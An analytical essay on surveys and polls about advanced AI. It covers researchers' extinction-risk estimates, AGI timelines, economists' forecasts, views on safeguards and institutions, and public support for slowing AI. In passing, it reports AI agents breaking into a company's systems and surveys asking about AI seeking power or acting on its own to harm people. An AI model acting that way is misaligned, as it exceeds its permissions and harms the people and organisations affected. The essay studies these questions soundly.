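AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it 21 months later as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The most detailed press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. The results are therefore weak evidence of what these researchers expected in 2026.

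On the general question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A small shift in answers was enough to double the median, because many people choose round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer at least 10%. Across the three versions of the question, that share rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The mean on the general question rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

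Neither average describes the typical researcher well. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%.

The surveys also cover alignment. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Expecting advanced AI to be far off would explain these answers, but so would doubting that anyone can make progress on the problem yet.

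The median respondent gave ten of eleven traits at least a 50% chance of describing some leading AI systems in 2043. The exception was taking actions to attain power, the trait most closely tied to the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The 2024 respondents also worried more about people misusing AI than about the goals of AI systems. Portfolio reports that 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

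### Whether early dates go with higher risk or a slower pace

AI Impacts asks what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 39% | 34% |

(The 2024 figures are Portfolio's and add up to 97%. Rounding can't explain the whole gap, so one of them may be slightly wrong.) Between the two waves, the forecast date for HLMI moved five years closer and estimated risk rose a little. The share who preferred slower progress hardly changed, though within it the group who wanted much slower progress grew from 5% to 9%. If expecting HLMI sooner strongly increased support for a slowdown, we might expect the total share to have risen too. This is weak evidence, because the change in dates was small and different people answered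 each time.

The question also doesn't measure support for a policy. Respondents are told to assume that any change in speed affects all projects equally, which removes the worry that a slowdown would let China or a careless company take the lead. A respondent could prefer slower progress under that assumption and still oppose every slowdown a government has proposed.

A better test would compare each person's predicted date for HLMI with their own answers about risk and speed. Grace and colleagues' main text doesn't report that comparison, although it does report that risk estimates varied little with seniority and were higher among people who had already thought about AI risk. The anonymised data are public, so the comparison could still be made. If AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, roughly 800 people in the 2023 wave answered both the HLMI question and the general extinction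 question, enough to detect a correlation of 0.1 about four times out of five. Any analysis would have to account for where people studied, since researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

Even that test might understate the importance of timelines, because the general extinction question has no deadline. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2035 could give the same 10% answer as someone who expects it in 2135. On a third version of the question, which adds a limit of 100 years, 41% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% on the version without a limit. So most researchers who see a serious risk seem to expect it within a century, whereas the sceptics in FRI's debate spread their risk over a thousand years.

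### The objection that the survey presupposes its answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey is written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some questions require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion.

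Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that it's important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That defends the choice of subject but doesn't address the assumption. Still, assuming HLMI doesn't seem to have inflated the survey's estimates. When respondents had to assume HLMI, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and the mean was 9%. On the general extinction question, which mentions only "future AI advances", 47% gave at least a 10% chance, and the mean was 16.2%. The formats differed, though. In the first question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and in the second they gave a single probability.

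AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. But all four mention extinction, so they can't show how much researchers think about it unprompted. Portfolio cites a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. Dietterich's objection to the survey's emphasis is stronger than his objection to its numbers.

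Telling researchers to assume that HLMI will arrive is a problem for studying timelines, because it asks them to set aside the belief whose effect we want to measure. A researcher who thinks HLMI will never arrive has the longest possible timeline, and may be unworried for that reason.

Other critics objected to the survey's questions and sample. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen or when AI would gain the necessary abilities. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. They accept the more basic criticism that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters and that their answers vary too much with the wording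 of the questions for any single figure to be a reliable guide.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and many of their forecasts can soon be checked against events. FRI's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, includes forecasts of METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. When the survey opened in April, the horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours.

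| Median forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The three groups nearly agreed about 2026, but their forecasts of when an AI will do a full day's programming were up to nine years apart. If the horizon kept doubling at the rate each group expected for the rest of 2026, it would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027 on all three forecasts. So every group expected progress to slow, or at least thought it might, and the public expected this most. Much of the disagreement about the later milestone is therefore about whether the present trend will last.

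Forecasts for when AI will match people at all intellectual work are much later. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Without assuming that AGI arrives this century, the chance of it by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. AI Impacts' researchers had given an earlier date, 2042, for HLMI, which seems harder because it covers every task, including physical ones. Neither 2042 nor 2050 can be taken as the expert view.

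LEAP also collects forecasts about AI's role in the economy. According to Portfolio, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the public expected 10%. The experts disagreed widely in earlier results summarised by Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The most optimistic quarter thought AI-discovered drugs would make up half of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter said a tenth. The median expert also expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

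Wladawsky-Berger also repeats FRI's figure of a 23% chance of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, which FRI has since corrected. FRI had asked panellists to predict how the panel would vote on which scenario came closest to reality. The revised *Introducing LEAP* explains that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid one. An expert could be almost sure that progress will be slow and still expect about a quarter of the panel to disagree.

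These forecasts don't cover what panellists want governments to do. FRI could still test whether panellists who expect AI milestones sooner also give higher risk estimates, because it also asked in the spring of 2026 about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr. It would also be useful to compare superforecasters with experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI gold medal in mathematics later than experts did and were much less worried about extinction. By 2026 they expected key milestones sooner than experts did. If timelines drive estimated risk, the gap between the two groups' risk estimates should have narrowed or reversed, though changes in who takes part could have the same effect.

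### A poll that asked about dates and policy

Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results of an October 2026 poll by the online publication Cybernews. The poll covered 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that no journal had reviewed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. This is a lower standard than HLMI. Of the respondents, 22% said such a system already exists, 24% expected one within two years, and 19% expected one in three to five. Only 6% thought superintelligence exists, which suggests that respondents distinguished AI that matches people from AI that far exceeds them.

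*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development, with 39% wanting to slow it and 16% wanting a temporary halt. Another 25% wanted to keep the current pace. If the respondents were a random sample, the true share in favour of slowing or stopping could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. The real uncertainty is greater because they were a small group who chose to answer an online poll, a few weeks after the head of Anthropic had called for a slower pace.

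The two published totals don't show that researchers want a slowdown because they expect AGI soon. The percentages imply that 68 people thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and that 56 of the 102 who answered the question about pace wanted to slow or halt development. Support for slowing among people with short timelines could be anything from under a third, if everyone with a longer timeline supported it, to over four fifths, if nobody with a longer timeline did.

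Respondents' main worries are another reason for caution. The largest group (38%) named human misuse as the greatest risk of the next ten years, followed by structural effects such as concentrated power (28%) and misaligned AI (20%). Someone who wants a slowdown because they worry about cyberattacks by criminals may not care much about when AGI arrives.

### Short timelines without a slowdown, and rules without short timelines

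The same totals do show that some researchers expect AGI soon but don't ask for a slowdown. Even with the largest possible overlap, at least 11 people who thought AGI existed or was at most five years away didn't choose to slow or halt development, though some of them may have been undecided. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who seem to live as before. A survey would record their short timelines, but that belief may have little influence on what else they think or do.

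Others expect advanced AI soon and actively oppose limits on it. Accelerationists expect great benefits from AI and see delay as harmful, so an earlier arrival date makes limits seem worse to them. The company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are a milder case, since most of them want only the tools for a slowdown.

Many people also favour regulation without expecting AGI soon. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, support transparency rules. Several critics of AI Impacts' survey want governments to deal with discrimination, privacy and labour rights, which existing systems already affect. Van Erven called talk of extinction a smokescreen that draws attention away from more urgent problems. Learning that AGI was 50 years away would give these people no reason to change their minds about such rules.

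The relationship between timelines and support for a particular measure might not be linear. Suppose a treaty would take five years to negotiate. People who expect superintelligence in two years may think the treaty would come too late, and people who expect it in 60 may see no need to start negotiating yet, so support could be highest among those who expect it in about ten. The correlation could then be close to zero even though timelines strongly affect support. An experiment that gave participants only two arrival dates could also miss the effect, since dates on opposite sides of the peak could produce equal support.

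## Beliefs about whether institutions will adapt

The two groups in FRI's debate disagreed on institutional questions like whether governments could negotiate a treaty in five years, or at all. But their forecasts were too inconsistent to show which group expected more government action, partly because "institutions will adapt" covers several beliefs, and a person can hold one without the others.

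Beliefs about how quickly institutions will act are the easiest to measure, since researchers can ask how likely a particular law is to be in force by a certain date. Trust is a belief about motives, such as whether a company, ministry or international body will act in the public interest. A third belief is about how much safeguards would reduce the risk if adopted. Someone might think a regulator is honest but slow, or that it is quick but lacks effective rules. People also differ on how quickly they expect AI to spread through the economy, which affects how long everyone has to adjust.

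Surveys need to ask separately whether people trust international bodies and whether they think those bodies are effective. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They had a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, US national security practitioners surveyed for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) rated international coordination as the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The two groups answered different questions,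 so both results could be right. Someone can believe that the United Nations means well but can't make the United States and China do anything.

### Why distrust can point either way

Suppose two people say they don't trust their government to handle AI. One thinks it will take years to react to a new danger, so wants strict legal limits now. The other thinks officials would use a licensing system to reward allies and watch opponents, so opposes creating one. Naam's objection to central control is of the second kind. Both people would get the same score on a question about "trust in government". If there were equal numbers of each, no correlation between trust and support for licensing would appear in the survey, even though distrust determined everyone's position.

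People who fear regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who oversee them, can also support different policies. Capture was among the top concerns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Someone with this fear might oppose a new agency, or might prefer a flat ban because it leaves officials less to decide. Several of the national security practitioners worried that government has too little technical expertise to check what companies tell it. They wanted more public research into AI's limitations, which would mean a more capable state.

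A licensing law moves power from companies to officials, so people's relative trust in the two probably matters more than their trust in either alone. A person who trusts neither may still support the law if they trust companies less than officials.

Confidence in institutions could also either raise or lower support for new limits on AI, because it makes the limits seem more likely to work but less necessary. In a very simple model, someone thinks there is a chance c that institutions will handle a danger without new limits, and the same chance that they would enforce new limits properly. The limits help only if institutions would otherwise fail but would enforce the limits. If those two things are independent, the chance of that is c × (1 − c), which is 9% when c is 10% or 90%, and 25% when c is 50%. Very pessimistic and very confident people would then see equally little benefit in the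 limits, the pessimists because they expect poor enforcement and the confident because they expect institutions to cope anyway.

I don't know of a survey that both separates these kinds of distrust and asks about limits on frontier AI. Existing studies better measure the other parts of the belief.

### Whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects

The best evidence on how AI spreads through the economy comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted finished it.

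Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

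The scenarios described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone used it. Economists gave the three scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Respondents then forecast economic outcomes overall and in each scenario.

The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 3.3% in the first period and 3.5% in the second, while AI specialists expected 5.3% in the second. Economists also thought rapid progress would reduce the share of adults working or looking for work from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 55% by 2050. These are large changes, but the United States has had similar growth and participation rates before.

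Forecasters can disagree about growth because they hold different beliefs about AI's capability or about its effects. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.5% without rapid AI progress and 4.5% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.7% and 3.1%, and they differ only because of beliefs about capability. Now suppose both still expect 2.5% without rapid progress and give it a 20% chance, but one thinks it would mean growth of 3% and the other 7%. Their forecasts are then 2.6% and 3.4%, and they differ only because of beliefs about effects.

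Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, pooled the distributions, and divided the total variance by source. Most of it came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The rest came from disagreement between forecasters, either about AI's capability or about its effects at a given level of capability.

| Economists' forecasts | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about capability |
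|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2030 | 85.7% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

For forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects was about 50 times as large as disagreement about its capability. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

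The raw forecasts show why the capability share is so small. An economist at the 25th percentile gave the rapid scenario a 6.7% chance, and one at the 75th percentile gave it 20%. The median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, so moving that 13.3-point difference in probability from slow to rapid raises expected growth by only 0.17 percentage points. But when economists all assumed rapid progress, their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% at the 25th percentile to 4.5% at the 75th, a gap of 1.6 points.

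### How far to trust that result

I think the conclusion is right for these economists, but the table exaggerates it. Karger and colleagues had asked for full ranges of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and overall, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios in the calculation. Economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was, with quartiles of 16.8% and 60%. When one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects.

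Median growth was 0.6 points higher in the moderate scenario than in the slow one, so a 43-point difference in probability corresponds to about 0.26 points of growth. The quartiles of economists' overall growth forecasts were 1 point apart. By this rough estimate, counting this disagreement properly would make capability several times more important than the table suggests, but capability would still explain much less than effects do.

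The results for 2050 have another problem, which is that the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not over the following 20 years. Two economists who accept the same scenario could still disagree about whether AI will keep improving, and the method would again count this as disagreement about effects. This might be one reason why disagreement about effects accounts for so much more of the variance in labour force participation forecasts for 2050 than for 2030.

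Karger and colleagues point out that respondents may also have imagined different abilities within the same scenario, such as excellent software and clumsy robots. They think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way. They also suspect that showing respondents historical data drew their forecasts towards the past. If so, this may have made the scenarios' effects look more alike and made disagreement about capability look less important.

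"Effects" also covers much more than institutions. Economists most often explained their growth forecasts by citing slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. But they also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. The clearest separate measure of adoption is the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. Economists estimated that it would rise from about 3% in 2024 to 10% in 2030, or 24% if AI progress was rapid. Economists and superforecasters disagreed widely about the share in 2050 even when both assumed the same rapid progress in AI. The median economist expected 62% and the median superforecaster 33%.

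This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the main obstacles to rapid change lie outside the AI system. It is less relevant to the risk of catastrophe, because attackers don't have to wait for employers to adopt AI, and slow adoption doesn't mean that governments will respond quickly.

### Economic forecasts and economic policies

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt six policies, five of which would tax AI or help people who lose work to it.

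| Share in favour | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Federal job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

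The sixth was a government programme to speed up AI research and infrastructure, which 21.1% of superforecasters and 44.6% of the public supported.

Differences in economic forecasts don't explain these results well. The public's overall forecasts of growth and employment were close to the economists', yet the public was four times as likely to support a job guarantee. Economists' support didn't follow their own forecasts of each policy's effects either. They expected a job guarantee to raise labour force participation by 1 percentage point in 2030, the most of any policy, and a basic income to lower it by 2 points, but they were nearly three times as likely to support the basic income as the job guarantee.

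Economists also doubted that the government would act soon. Their median estimates of the chance that each policy would be in place by the end of 2026 ranged from under 1% for the basic income and job guarantee to 15% for the programme to speed up AI. Many respondents in every group thought rapid progress would make such policies more likely in the longer term, so beliefs about whether institutions will adapt partly depend on beliefs about how capable AI will become.

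These comparisons between groups and between policies don't show whether an economist who expects slow adoption is less likely to support retraining than a colleague who expects fast adoption. Karger and colleagues could test this, because the same people answered the questions about adoption and about policy. The result would still be about jobs and incomes, and might not apply to measures against catastrophe, such as licensing or a pause.

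### How much safeguards would help

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts more directly about safeguards in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and can then change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be over the next five years.

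The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further safeguards specific to AI. In the other, they put "pragmatic mitigations" in place. Under business as usual, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. With the mitigations, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. All 24 remained above 5%.

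A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. This is much smaller than an existential catastrophe. Unemployment could therefore qualify even if it caused no deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms at these thresholds may not be equally bad.

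The fall from 18 risks to five reflects how much the experts thought safeguards would help if organisations and governments adopted them. It doesn't show whether they expected adoption, because each scenario specified what to assume. Suppose two experts agree that a risk is 20% under business as usual and 8% with safeguards, but one thinks there is a 90% chance that governments and companies will adopt the safeguards and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. Their overall risk estimates would be 9.2% and 18.8%, but they would give identical answers in a study like this one.

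The 12 points that safeguards would remove are a reason to require them, and the 8 points that remain are a reason to consider something stronger, such as restricting which systems companies may build. Someone who thinks safeguards work well but that nobody will adopt them might want a law requiring them, while someone who thinks they barely work might want a pause.

Counting risks above 10% is a crude way to measure the effect of safeguards, because a risk that fell from 10.5% to 9.5% would drop off the list while one that fell from 21% to 11% would stay on it. The experts put dangerous capabilities at 21.5% under business as usual, so that risk could have halved and stayed above 10%. They put competition between developers or states at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). It isn't among the five risks that remained above 10% with mitigations, so the experts must have thought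 the mitigations would reduce it by about 40% or more. That is a lot of confidence in safeguards against an AI race, which would presumably need rivals to cooperate. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it.

The experts also gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and thought users and the public were the most vulnerable. But someone can believe that governments should act and still expect them not to, or oppose a particular law.

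### Whether governments will keep up

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked more than 350 foreign policy experts from around the world about AI governance in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep pace with AI. Three quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments.

The headline result is weaker evidence of doubt about institutions than the question about keeping pace. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, the experts rated how coherent AI governance would be on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 29, and more than 80% chose a number below 50. But fragmented governance could still be strong, for example if the European Union, China and the United States each had strict rules that conflicted with one another.

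The experts agreed much less about how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. They split almost evenly between a few and dozens, and only 10% chose a score near the middle.

More than 70% of respondents said a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and a similar share said the same of a binding international treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations overstated the first figure when it said that over 70% consider an accident the "most likely trigger for change", because respondents were judging what each event would do if it happened, not how likely it was. More than 60% also expected a serious accident to leave frontier AI in fewer hands, so someone who worries about concentrated power could fear the response to an accident as well as the accident itself.

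The Institute for Security and Technology, another US think tank, asked national security practitioners what was holding back the country's defences against AI threats. It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys, 87% of them from people who had worked in the US government. Respondents most often chose speed of response (59%), followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%).

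The practitioners had more faith in technical measures. About three quarters gave testing and evaluation one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale for reducing catastrophic risk, compared with 44% for international coordination. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, and warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely.

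Timing could also have affected the results. Tkeshelashvili, quoted in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), says the survey opened on 30 April, just after Anthropic revealed its Claude Mythos model. It closed on 15 July, just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If accidents do change expectations about governments, respondents might have answered differently in August.

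### Whether doubters want different policies

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise their findings as broad support for guardrails but low confidence that institutions can deliver them. Support was high for some measures: 96% of respondents thought that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on weapons that use AI. In an optional section for people with cybersecurity expertise, nearly all respondents favoured some regulatory standard, and most preferred a mix of federal and sector-specific rules.

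These totals don't show whether the people with low confidence are the ones who want guardrails. But doubt about international coordination doesn't always lead people to reject it. 61% supported arms control and only 44% rated international coordination as effective, so at least about one in six respondents supported arms control without rating coordination as effective. They may have thought an agreement was worth attempting even if its chance of success was modest.

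The practitioners were also divided when asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, with 38% wanting a balance, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. We can't tell from the published results whether people who thought the government was slow were more likely to want AI to slow down or to want the government to speed up.

The data could show whether the 59% who named speed of response differ from everyone else in their preferences on speed and safety. With 111 people, this comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared two answers from the same person at least once, when they checked estimates of catastrophic risk against the level each person considered acceptable. Of the 56 people who gave both, 45% put the risk in a higher range than they thought society should accept, and another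 16% put it in the same range.

The Council on Foreign Relations has a larger sample, but its summary gives only totals for the whole panel, so it doesn't show how confidence in institutions relates to policy views. Comparing individual answers wouldn't help much either, because only about 18 of the 350 experts thought domestic institutions would keep pace. When nearly all the experts agree on that question, their answers can correlate only weakly with support for a policy that divides the panel evenly. They must disagree about policy mostly for other reasons, which could include what kind of failure they expect.

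## From estimated risk to support for a policy

A person's support for a policy can depend more on how much of the risk they think it would remove, and with what downsides, than on how large they think the risk is.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and that a licensing law would remove a tenth of that risk, or 0.5 percentage points. Ben puts the risk at 20% but thinks companies would find ways around the law, so it would remove only a hundredth of the risk, or 0.2 points. If each of them would accept the law's drawbacks, such as slower medical research, only for a reduction of at least 0.3 points, Ana will support the law and Ben will oppose it, even though his estimate of the risk is four times hers.

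Ana would oppose the law too if she thought it would help a less careful country take the lead and so add 0.3 points to the risk, because the net reduction would then be only 0.2 points. Concern about concentrated power could also turn her against it, even if her 5% estimate doesn't include that danger. If she thinks licensing adds a 1% chance that a few people gain permanent control over everyone else, and considers this half as bad as the catastrophe, the added harm cancels the law's entire 0.5-point benefit.

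Ben may still want a stronger policy. If he thinks an international halt would remove half the risk, he expects it to lower the risk by 10 percentage points, 50 times as much as the licensing law would. A high risk estimate could therefore predict support for a halt but not for licensing.

Ben's belief that advanced AI is very hard to control makes him worried, but it also makes him doubt that licensing would help. Among people who all reason like Ben, risk estimates might not predict support for a given law. If three people put the risk at 5%, 10% and 20%, and thought a law would remove a tenth, a twentieth and a fortieth of it, respectively, they would all expect the law to reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points.

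### What AI researchers worry about and want

People can also support rules for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. They invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. Between June and July 2024, 7.6% started the survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses.

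Of the 3,718 people who answered the question about their main worry, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

The 3.4% leaves out some people with closely related worries. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that another 4% named alignment and control. Adding the categories for advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%, since one answer could count in up to three categories. That is still only about half the share who mentioned some kind of bad use.

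The researchers wanted rules even though most were optimistic about AI. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, but more than 65% thought companies should face some limit on using publicly available text and images to train their models. So more than half wanted a limit without thinking that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, which would rule out some of the strictest proposals for controlling them.

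Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), but they were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. This runs against the idea that worry leads to support for restraint. However, the researchers who named these worries may not be the ones who wanted faster development, since 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named some other worry. Thinking that AGI is inevitable is also different from expecting it soon.

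People can support regulating AI without fearing it. In *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, people who were comfortable with a medical AI tool were more likely to want the US drug regulator to approve it. They may have seen approval as a sign that the tool was safe and effective.

### What Americans say about the pace of AI

US polls in 2026 found wide support for slowing AI down, but the level of support depended on the question. Hendrix (2026) compared five of these polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

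| Poll | What it asked | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly", about right or too slow | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Whether companies should stop or slow down "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% | Not published | Not published |
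| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI in the US "is developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% | 82% | 59% |

Three of these polls measured only opinions about the pace. CBS News and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, which is closer to policy, but neither asked whether the government should require it.

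The CBS News and Quinnipiac polls, taken about a week apart, found similar support for slowing AI development (43% and 47%) but different support for stopping it (12% and 30%). Quinnipiac's question gave people a reason to stop and a point at which development could resume, while CBS News offered only "stop development". This difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, though news about AI between the two polls may have contributed.

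Americans want the government to act on AI for reasons besides the danger of losing control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most also considered limiting environmental harm highly important. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but these totals don't show whether the people who worry also want a slowdown.

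### Testing, bans and off switches

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers more specific measures. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation but describes its research as independent, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels in June 2026.

In several questions, voters had to choose between two approaches:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
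|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

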